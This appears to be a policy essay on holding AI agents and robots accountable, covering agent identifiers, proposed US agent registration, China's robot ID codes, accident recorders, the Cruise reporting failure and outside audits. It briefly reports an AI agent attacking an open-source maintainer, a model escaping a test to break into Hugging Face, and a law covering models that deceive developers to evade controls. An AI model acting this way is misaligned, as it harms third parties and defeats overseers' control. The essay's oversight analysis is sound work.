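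How much the seller can prove depends on what the agent signed. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, the signature must cover the seller's web domain but need not cover the contents of the order. Unless the agent also signs a digest, a short code computed from those contents, the signature does not prove which date the agent asked for, and someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different order at the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Chan and colleagues warn that a forged identifier could lead to accusations against innocent users, and that investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive. The trail also does not settle who is liable for the price of the ticket.

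In the matplotlib dispute, an identifier would have helped Scott Shambaugh only if somebody had verified the person behind it. If GitHub had required every agent's account to be linked to a verified operator, he could have asked GitHub on the first day to contact that person or stop the agent, instead of waiting for an anonymous confession. A Web Bot Auth signature alone would have helped much less, because the operator ran a private copy of OpenClaw and could have published a key on a website that named nobody, or signed nothing. Even the operator's name would not have shown whether a person or the software decided to attack him. An identifier could have prevented the attack only if the risk of exposure had made the operator supervise the agent more closely.

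### Why operators would adopt identifiers

Operators who mean harm will not volunteer for an identifier, so the usefulness of identifiers depends heavily on what others refuse to agents without one. Chan and colleagues see an encouraging precedent in HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which became normal without a central enforcer partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. Banks could similarly require identifiers for large transactions, and telephone companies could require them before connecting an agent's calls. Websites could slow down unidentified software, or let identified agents skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Governments could require identifiers for services where mistakes have serious consequences.

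The paper nevertheless recommends only limited experiments, in which agents without identifiers can still use services. A universal requirement could shut out people who run agents on their own computers, unless they had a free and simple way to get identifiers. People could also lend their identifiers to others, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. The paper's evidence that identifiers would help consists of hypothetical cases, which support a trial better than a universal requirement.

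Use of the simpler signatures is growing slowly. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. The IETF group had planned to submit its technical standard for approval by April 2026, but it did not adopt the current draft until five months after that date. Neither that draft nor the group's charter covers how a user delegates authority to an agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that an exploratory session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting discussed delegation and traceability. Flanagan left asking why people want to identify agents and what identification would mean for those the agents act for.

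### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed rewarding operators who register their agents. He introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026 (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would require large online platforms to let people use agents of their choice on the same terms as they use the platform themselves. An Amazon customer, for example, could use an independent shopping agent instead of Amazon's own.

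In exchange, companies that provide such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says registration should keep out malicious software that poses as a helpful tool, and cites the app linked to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data.

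The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that U.S. Senator Warner released in June, shows how registration might work. It would cover platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and then it or an independent certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. Certifiers would publish their standards and reassess agents periodically, and the FTC could not recognise a certifier that earned most of its revenue from a single platform or agent provider. The law would presume that a certified agent met its duties to its user unless someone proved otherwise. The FTC could remove providers that broke those duties from the register, and platforms could refuse agents whose providers had not registered. People who run an agent only for themselves would also count as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register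 before using a platform's access point for agents.

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that the draft would also make providers link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The draft does not expressly require this. It would have the FTC ensure that platforms can verify a request made on a user's behalf, which might not involve recording a name. The duty to register would at least give an injured person a company to approach.

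The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to find suitable open standards or write its own. The standards would cover limited permissions that users can cancel, immediate notice of a cancellation, proof of an agent's identity and registration, and auditable records of its actions. NIST would thus have to fill the main gaps in Web Bot Auth, and the law firm DWT (2026) notes that NIST might draw on the IETF's work to do so.

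The bill would help users more than the people their agents deal with. Under the June draft, agents must keep records in real time and show them to the user on request, but the user may have them deleted. That clause would give the seller in the dispute over Maya's ticket no right to see the records. DWT also points out that the bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. When Warner promoted the bill, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. A registry would have been little use there, because those agents broke in without requesting access from any platform.

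Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, sympathises with the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet build what it requires. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) argues that no reliable method exists for recording why an agent acted as it did, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. It can be hard to tell whether an agent that bought the wrong thing misjudged what its user wanted or was secretly serving the seller. These objections count more against the duty of loyalty than against the registry, because a regulator can list who provides an agent without being able to explain its choices. Goodman also thinks the law could advance the technology if the government supported independent auditing.

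In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman warns that the registration requirement in particular may assume more independence than the FTC now has. If a president used the FTC to punish a provider, that provider's agents could lose their right of access to every large platform at once.

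## The case for marking and registering robots

A shop can turn away a software agent that has no identifier, but a robot on the pavement may film or run into people who never agreed to deal with it. The robot's owner has a contract and a manual and knows which company to call, while a bystander usually has only what is visible on the machine. Supporters of marks and registers want bystanders to be able to find whoever is responsible from that information alone.

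In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, the security researcher Brittany Postnikoff describes how hard it was to find out what the robots at South Korea's Incheon Airport stored in 2019 and who was responsible for it. The robots scanned boarding passes, led travellers to check-in counters, and took photographs for people who typed in an email address. She found no answers on the airport's website. She eventually learned from news articles that the airport ran the robots and the electronics company LG had developed them, but either could have been responsible for the data, and she had no privacy policy from either. A traveller with a complaint would probably have given up sooner than Postnikoff, who studies robots professionally.

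A company logo on the robot would not have been enough, because anyone can print one. People also tend to trust a robot that appears to have a job. In a 2017 experiment, students repeatedly let a robot posing as a delivery robot into a locked dormitory, some even after realising that it could be carrying a bomb. A mark therefore protects people only if they can check it against a source that the robot's owner does not control.

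### Licence plates and a family register

Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry association, proposed a public registry in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020). She drew on the British principle that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. She suggested that robots in public spaces carry a licence plate that identifies the robot and the responsible organisation, and links to a database of owners and operators. She also wanted ombudspeople to mediate between the public and policymakers, which would help people whose complaints the company ignores. Her proposal leaves open who may search the database, and which organisation goes on the plate when one company owns the robot and another steers it.

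Jones (2018), in *The Robot Koseki*, doubts that car registration is a good model. The owner of a registered car is usually not responsible when somebody else crashes it, and people can still drive an unregistered car on the road. Company registers are little better, because corporations "seem to have evolved so as to deliberately obfuscate" who is responsible for what they do. The European Parliament had recommended an EU-wide register of advanced robots, but Jones is not sure that it had anything more ambitious in mind than a register of this kind.

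He prefers Japan's family register, the *koseki*. Each entry covers a couple and their children. A wedding has no legal effect until the couple registers it, and officials reject any filing that would break the rules, so bigamy is almost impossible. An extract from the register therefore shows a person's current status, whereas an American marriage certificate proves only that two people married on a past date. Each entry also links to the one before it, so an heir can trace a family back through several generations.

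Jones thinks a robot resembles a child in that it moves unpredictably, can hurt people, and has a group of people behind it, namely the manufacturer, programmer, owner and user. A register on this model would list these people and show who now has authority over the robot, much as the koseki, Japan's family register, shows which parent is responsible for a child after a divorce. If a sale took effect only on registration, as a marriage does in Japan, buyer and seller would both have a reason to keep the entry up to date.

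Jones would encourage registration by attaching legal advantages to it. For example, the law might protect recordings in a registered home robot from police searches. If a registered robot injured somebody, the victim would have to prove negligence, while the people responsible for an unregistered robot would have to pay no matter how careful they had been. The register would also settle the long dispute about what counts as a robot, because the law could apply its special rules to anything registered.

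The koseki also limits what strangers learn. A school that asks for an extract finds out who has parental authority, whereas an American school may receive court papers full of details about the parents' divorce. Similarly, a pedestrian injured by a robot could learn who is responsible for it without learning what it does in its owner's home. But Jones acknowledges that the koseki is rigid, invades privacy and has discriminatory foundations, and he does not recommend it for regulating people.

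A register can also be clear but fail to match real life. When a Japanese airliner crashed in 1966, the dead included twelve newlywed couples, none of whom had registered their marriages, which reportedly complicated compensation talks. A robot register would have the same weakness whenever an owner lent a robot to a neighbour or hired it out for a weekend.

### China's 29-character code

China has gone furthest in putting a register into practice. On 22 May 2026 a standards committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a permanent code, as 陈 reported in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!* (2026) for the newspaper Global Times. Until then, manufacturers had used incompatible codes, and it was often unclear who should answer for an accident. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains the code's four parts:

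| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 2 | Country of origin |
| 4 | Manufacturer |
| 6 | Model, including its technical features |
| 17 | The individual robot |

The committee consulted more than 50 manufacturers. One of the standard's drafters told Global Times that the technology was easy, but that it was hard to get companies to agree because the large ones already had their own numbering systems. The new code lets companies include their existing numbers.

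The ID code China is giving every humanoid robot identifies the manufacturer and the machine, but has no field for the owner or operator. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the code "captures everything", including the history of the robot's software training, but that history is in the records linked to the code.

The accompanying standard covers the robot's whole life. A manufacturer may not ship a robot without a code, and every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in a product database. If a defect affects many robots, the manufacturer must recall them and update their entries. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must then link the robot to its code again and retest it, according to *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (周, 2026). The robot keeps the same code throughout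 its life, so without this step the entry could describe a machine that had since changed considerably.

Before a robot is recycled, its stored data must be erased and all its links to accounts and services removed. This protects people whom the robot has filmed, but erasing the data before an investigation could destroy evidence. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) also notes that nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

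The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, told 周 that without reliable, real-time data it is hard to tell whether a defect or misuse caused an accident. A pilot project in Hubei province shows how much data the system could eventually include. Chen and Liu (2026) report in *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* that the project's platform can show the wear on a robot's joints, the state of its battery and the accuracy of its movements at any time. A second owner could use the robot's code to check how well it had performed and who had serviced it.

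By the launch, the national platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies. That is almost twice the 14,400 humanoids that China shipped in 2025, according to an industry report that Chen and Liu cite. The same report counted more than 140 Chinese manufacturers, so some were probably still outside the system. The platform's figures are for codes issued, so they are little help in judging how many robots carry a legible mark or how often anyone updates the records.

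### Whether the Chinese system binds, and who can use it

The legal position was weaker than the strict rule of "no code, no market access" that Xinhua describes. Guangming Daily reported in June that only a group standard existed, while mandatory standards were in preparation. In China, industry bodies issue group standards, and companies choose whether to adopt them. More than 30 leading manufacturers had signed agreements to take part. In August the ministry again proposed standard identifiers for humanoids, in a draft plan for at least 100 standards (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

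On 5 November 2026, China's industry ministry published draft measures that would be binding if adopted. They cover robots of every kind, including industrial and service robots. According to *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, manufacturers would have to mark each robot before it left the factory, in human-readable, machine-readable and digital forms, with the digital form stored in the robot. The mark would have to be visible, durable and hard to replace. The manufacturer would then have 20 working days to file the code and would be responsible for the accuracy of the entry.

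To prevent manufacturers from hoarding codes, the draft would normally limit a year's applications to three times the previous year's output, and the platform would cancel any codes that manufacturers had not filed by the end of the following January. Manufacturers would only have to file their own serial numbers for robots already sold, so older machines could stay on the streets without the new mark.

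The draft measures would require manufacturers to follow a national standard that is formally voluntary. The technology site IT之家 explains in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) that such a standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation refers to it. But the standard was also still a draft in November, and the public could comment on the measures until 5 December, so neither yet bound manufacturers.

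Reports conflict on whether a member of the public can look up a robot. Guangming Daily reported that people could scan a robot's "ID card" in the street to see its manufacturer, model and production date. Eight days later, Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) described dedicated ID cards as a future feature. Public scanning was therefore probably still only a plan in June. Even if it works as promised, it will not tell a passer-by who sent the robot into the street. Guangming Daily mentions a humanoid that reportedly startled people in Macau in March, after which police took it away. A scan would have shown those people only its manufacturer, model and production date.

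### Drones and delivery carts

The United States has more experience with marking drones. Remote ID, a rule the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has fully enforced since March 2024, requires most drones to broadcast a radio signal in flight. The signal contains a serial number or temporary code, the drone's position, height and speed, and the pilot's position. If an owner has added a broadcasting module to an older drone, the signal gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's position.

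Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to the owner's name, which it can share with the police. Somebody with a drone hovering over their garden can therefore find the pilot's location but not their name. This protects the pilot's identity better than their safety, because an angry neighbour can walk over and confront them.

If only officials can look up owners' names, the scheme depends on those officials knowing how. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that state, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was working on a tool to give the police owners' details, but had no timetable for it.

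Delivery robots have a cheaper and more direct system. Virginia's 2017 law, one of the first in the United States, requires each robot to carry a plate or marker with its own number and the owner's name and contact details. City permits often require a number and a contact too. If a robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, the person in the wheelchair can call the company immediately, without an app or a police officer. The number also helps a city tell whether ten complaints concern one faulty robot or ten. However, a call to the company leaves no public record, and unless the permit requires the company to pass complaints on, the city learns only what the company chooses to report.

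### The person at the controls

A plate cannot show whether a person is currently steering the robot. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid for the home. When Neo cannot do a chore, an employee can take over remotely and see through its cameras. Owners agree to this in advance, and can block off rooms or have the software blur people. But visitors and cleaners have not agreed to it, and may behave differently in front of a machine than they would in front of a stranger.

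Robotaxis raise a similar question. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses remote workers to advise a car that is unsure how to proceed, though it says they do not drive the car. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer said that some of these workers were in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about them, pressed for more disclosure about how companies use remote staff. Company-wide totals would help lawmakers decide whether remote workers need licences or training, but a cyclist could not learn from them whether anybody had seen him or her.

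A home robot could use a light to show when a remote worker is watching. In 2023 California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to fit turquoise lights that show other road users when a car is driving itself. Postnikoff proposes signs with a web address or QR code wherever robots operate, and a button on the robot that makes it explain its sensors and lets people opt out of the data it has already collected about them. The explanation could also include whether a remote worker can see or steer. She regards the button as a fallback because the robot may already have recorded a great deal about people by the time they are close enough to press it.

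A register would also need to record who can take control of a robot. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (陈, 原 and 李, 2026), points out that a single robot may depend on a manufacturer, a model developer, a cloud company and a local operator. It advises businesses to establish which of these can update or stop the robot remotely, and which holds the evidence needed to reconstruct what it did. A bystander who wants a robot to stop needs to know at once who can stop it, and whoever investigates afterwards needs to know who holds the evidence. That evidence may depend on an event recorder in the robot.

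### Traceability for the state and inspectability for the public

A register can let officials trace every robot while people in the street learn almost nothing. The Chinese committee's experts said the code would keep humanoids under control in any industry or job, and The Next Web describes the system as part of China's preference for "state visibility" into technology. Such a system can still protect bystanders. If batteries from one batch start catching fire, the authorities can find every affected robot, including those whose owners would not have heard of the fault. But bystanders then depend on officials to act for them, which is least reassuring when the police own the robot.

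Opening the whole register to the public would be a poor remedy, because the Hubei records could reveal where and when a robot works and, if it is in a home, a good deal about the household. The public needs only the operator's name, a contact who can stop the robot, and whether a person may be watching through it. Publishing those facts about a company's robot in a public place would do little harm to privacy, and an individual owner could be listed under a number that officials can trace, as drone pilots are. China's November draft would put a readable mark on every new robot, which is most of the physical work, but the mark would lead only to the manufacturer unless the ministry also required operators to register and let the public look them up.

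## The case for records that investigators can read

A register can lead an injured pedestrian to the right company, but the company may then deny that its robot did anything wrong. Witnesses can describe how the robot moved, but not whether it detected the pedestrian, what it decided to do, or whether a remote worker was steering it. Supporters of compulsory records therefore want every robot and agent to leave evidence that an outsider can read after something goes wrong.

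Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He also argued that it should be illegal to run such a system without something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka called their version of this device an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The box copies data from the robot's sensors, its decision-making and its motor commands, and stamps each record with the date and time. It can store camera images, sound, each joint's intended and actual positions,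 the battery level, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

When a recorder's memory is full, new records replace the oldest, so an investigator has to secure the data quickly. Aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. A short recording is of little use if the fault developed over a day.

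The draft standard requires the box to store the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, but makes sensor readings, motor commands and reasons for decisions optional, presumably because robots differ so much. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard while recording very little of what the robot did. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents that exposes accidental damage. The draft does not require a cryptographic checksum, so somebody who altered a record on purpose could compute a new code to match.

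Investigators would combine the box's data with what people remember. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, illustrate this with a fictional elderly woman, Rose, whose neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. Rose's care robot should have called for help, but a paramedic sees it wandering aimlessly. Rose remembers climbing on a chair and slipping. Her cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week. The robot's records do not show the fall. They do show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the devices in her home, that its sensors were producing faulty data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

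For each event, the investigators ask whether the accident would still have happened without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm, because the connection had failed and disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors. The investigators could not have found out about the disinfectant from the records, and the cleaner could not have known about the sensors. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway because it relied on the same hub. The investigators recommend adding a backup connection through the mobile phone network and having the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of Rose.

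In February 2024 the Bristol researchers tried the method on a staged accident with a real machine, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). A volunteer played "Paul", a warehouse worker wearing a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. Paul quarrelled with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Later a box fell on Paul. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and read the recorder's data.

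At the time of Paul's accident, every reading had dropped to zero, so the investigators correctly concluded that the frame had lost power. They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no arm movement during the quarrel, but an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing the signals from Paul's muscles. The recorder also took only one reading a second, so it might have missed a quick shove.

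### How much a recorder should record

The engineering body IEEE published its graded transparency standard as IEEE 7001 in March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, each level for accident investigators includes those below it:

| Level | What the robot must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of its surroundings before and during an accident |
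| 2 | A timed log of sensor data, users' commands and movements |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

They suggest level 3 for a robot that vacuums hospitals, since it has few behaviours and does not learn. A driverless car presumably needs more. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticises the recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why. The standard does not specify which level a product needs. A manufacturer can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, for example by giving users a manual, and Winfield and colleagues warn that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading.

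Level 4 is the hardest to reach because many robots run on neural networks, whose decisions even experts often cannot explain. A robot could produce an explanation in plain English, but Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, argue that investigators should not rely on it to establish what the robot did. An explanation composed afterwards may not match the process that led to the decision. A judge who knows little about AI may still trust the explanation more than a human witness's testimony, and a defendant may be unable to afford an expert to challenge it. Sometimes only the manufacturer can interpret the data, which is a problem if the manufacturer is a party to the case.

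Even so, the public seems to want recorders. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about a scenario in which an empty driverless car hits a girl and nobody sees it. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software that could not produce a record of such a collision, and 12% did not.

Learning from an accident also conflicts with punishing somebody for it. Aviation deals with this by holding separate inquiries for safety and for blame, and the law restricts the use of what safety investigators collect so that pilots and engineers will speak openly. Winfield and Winkle take these safety investigations as their model. But if accountability requires a sanction, as Kun argues, an investigation whose findings nobody may use against the operator does not provide it. A care home whose robot has hurt somebody may have neither kind of inquiry, and Winfield and Winkle do not say whom the family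 should contact.

### What Cruise told its regulators

The best-known failure to report a robot's accident happened despite an excellent recording. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

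According to the report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the taxi's cameras had recorded the whole incident. A 45-second video from nine angles was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff received no notice of it until 6:28. A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day.

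Overnight, Cruise's executives had focused on news stories that wrongly blamed their taxi for the first collision. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed this clip to regulators, but journalists saw a video that ended just before the taxi reached her.

Officials received different versions of the accident. The city's police, fire and transport agencies watched the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. In three other meetings, employees played or tried to play it, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings, because the company had decided to let the "video speak for itself". Fortune (2024) quotes the law firm's criticism of this "passive, nontransparent approach".

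One of those meetings was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise sent it the full video the same day. But the written report that Cruise had to file within a day left out the dragging, although NHTSA's rules specifically required a description of what happened after the crash. A second report, filed ten days after the accident, also left it out, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

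California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Cruise maintained that it had played the department the full video, and a forensic search of the company's systems could not establish which version the department saw.

Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and report to prosecutors every year for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, and California's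 utilities commission had fined it $112,500. Prosecutors counted the publication of Quinn Emanuel's findings in Cruise's favour.

The weakness was that the company under investigation held the recording, chose how to present it and wrote the summary. A better recorder would not have changed that. Investigators who could collect the data directly from the car would depend less on the operator's honesty. They would still have to study the data, because NHTSA had the full video within hours, yet the false summary stayed in its files. This is a reason to require both the raw data and an honest written account, so that officials can check one against the other.

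### Reporting crashes to the public

Cruise had to file those reports with NHTSA under a 2021 order that covers driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or in which the car hit a pedestrian. Companies had to report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly. A longer deadline gives a company more time to get the facts right, though Cruise knew the crucial fact on the first morning.

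NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely asked for this, while Waymo let the public read its accounts. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information, and in 2025 Tesla argued in court that competitors could use it to judge its software's progress.

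The argument for withholding information is plausible for software versions but weaker for the account of a collision on a public street, which anyone standing there could have seen. Withholding the account can hurt careful companies as well as protect careless ones, because readers may learn that a car hit a cyclist at 20 miles an hour without learning whether the cyclist had ridden through a red light.

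### Activity logs for software agents

An AI agent may leave no physical evidence of what it did, and the digital evidence may be spread over several companies' computers. The activity logs that Chan and colleagues propose would record an agent's inputs and outputs, including user requests, website responses and the agent's actions, along with changes to the agent itself. The logs could be complete or cover only significant actions, such as large payments.

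The company that hosts an agent and the services the agent uses are both well placed to keep records. The host can see almost everything that goes in and out of the agent, so its log is best for explaining the agent's behaviour as a whole. A service such as a bank or website sees only its own dealings with the agent, but it can record their effects. Scott Shambaugh's GitHub records came from a service of this kind, so they could not show what the agent's operator had asked it to do.

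Some harms emerge so slowly that the logs would have to be kept after the agent is retired. If an agent hires staff for a company over several years, a bias may become visible only when somebody compares hundreds of its decisions. Yet some hosts promise business customers not to store records of what their agents do. Such a host can still detect and block abuse as it happens, but investigators will have no record of anything its filter misses.

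The largest gap is agents that people run on their own machines. Anybody can download an open model and run it at home without a log. Chan and colleagues consider three ways to narrow the gap:

- Companies that rent out computing power could ask their largest customers to prove that they keep logs. This would reach somebody running thousands of agents, but not a hobbyist with one.
- Banks and websites could refuse agents without logs, as they might refuse agents without identifiers, though an agent may get in by imitating a human visitor.
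- Courts could treat users more leniently if they had adopted such safeguards before their agent did damage.

The last of these would at least give an honest hobbyist a reason to keep a log. The others carry a risk that Chan and colleagues take seriously. A few companies provide most of the world's rented computing, so if they monitored all their customers, they would be monitoring much of society.

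### When a model escapes from a test

Outsiders can be as dependent on a large developer's account as on an anonymous hobbyist's. The public learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI, whose system had escaped from a test. Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with the traces on its own servers, but those traces would not show what instructions the system had received or what it had done before it arrived. Only an examiner with access to OpenAI's internal records could check whether anyone had designed the system to hack.

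California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

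SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in this way.

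The developer need only give the date, explain why the event qualifies, say whether it involved internal use of the model, and add a short description in plain language, without attaching the logs. Cruise's false report was also a short description by the company, but NHTSA at least had a video to compare it with. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries. This may encourage developers to be frank with officials, but someone whose systems a model damaged could not look up what the developer reported.

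### Well-documented actions that nobody answers for

Even a complete log is useless to a person who cannot make anybody act on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They checked which safeguards a reader could make out:

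| Safeguard | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause for approval before an action with consequences | 6 | 40 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the damage | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to contest what happened | 1 | 28 |

Only one document clearly described a way to contest an outcome, and it was about AI design in general, not a working agent. Many others mentioned human review or undoing an action, but did not specify when the review would happen or what could be undone.

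These figures are weak evidence of how common the safeguards are in practice. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, and they do not report having a second person check their classifications. Research papers are usually about what an agent can do, and a company may describe its complaints procedure elsewhere. However, the 17 documents that were not research papers showed the same pattern.

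Shi and DiFranzo argue that this imbalance matters more as agents improve. People use an agent so they can stop watching it, which means something else has to catch its mistakes. If the only safeguard is a log, the user has to find the mistake afterwards, perhaps when it is too late to reverse. People other than the user may be even worse off. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket, the log may show every step and the policy the agent applied, but the passenger may not know that an agent was involved, has no reference number for what it did, and cannot require anyone to review it.

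Shambaugh was in much the same position, since his records gave him no power to make the operator explain or withdraw the attack. The Cruise recording had consequences because California could suspend the company's permit and federal prosecutors could bring a charge.

Shi and DiFranzo would give each important action a reference number that an affected person could quote, name who must review the complaint, and keep the evidence long enough for people to discover the harm. They do not conclude that companies should log more, because fuller logs could expose employees and customers to surveillance without helping anyone obtain a remedy. Under their proposal, an agent could edit a draft without asking, because the user can easily restore the old version. Before buying a nonrefundable ticket, it would have to show the user the exact itinerary and price, and something other than the agent would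 have to check them.

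## The case for examination by independent outsiders

Cruise's regulators could check the company's account of the accident against a video, but people who want to know whether an AI agent or robot is safe usually have only the developer's account. The developer chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and how to describe them, and it earns money from the product. Supporters of independent examination therefore want people outside the developer's control to be able to test the system. These examiners can find out what a machine would do in situations that have not yet arisen, which even good records of its past behavior cannot show.

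The case for outside examination holds even if developers are honest. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the American AI company Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

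Wording can mislead readers even if the figures are right. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers who had only the public version could not have known how close to two these figures were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

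### What each level of access can establish

An examiner can establish only what their access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes between querying a system, looking inside it, and learning how its developer built and released it. For an AI agent, it makes sense to add the agent's activity logs and settings, which would mostly count as deployment information under the paper's categories.

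| Level of access | What an examiner can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That the system fails in a particular way | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
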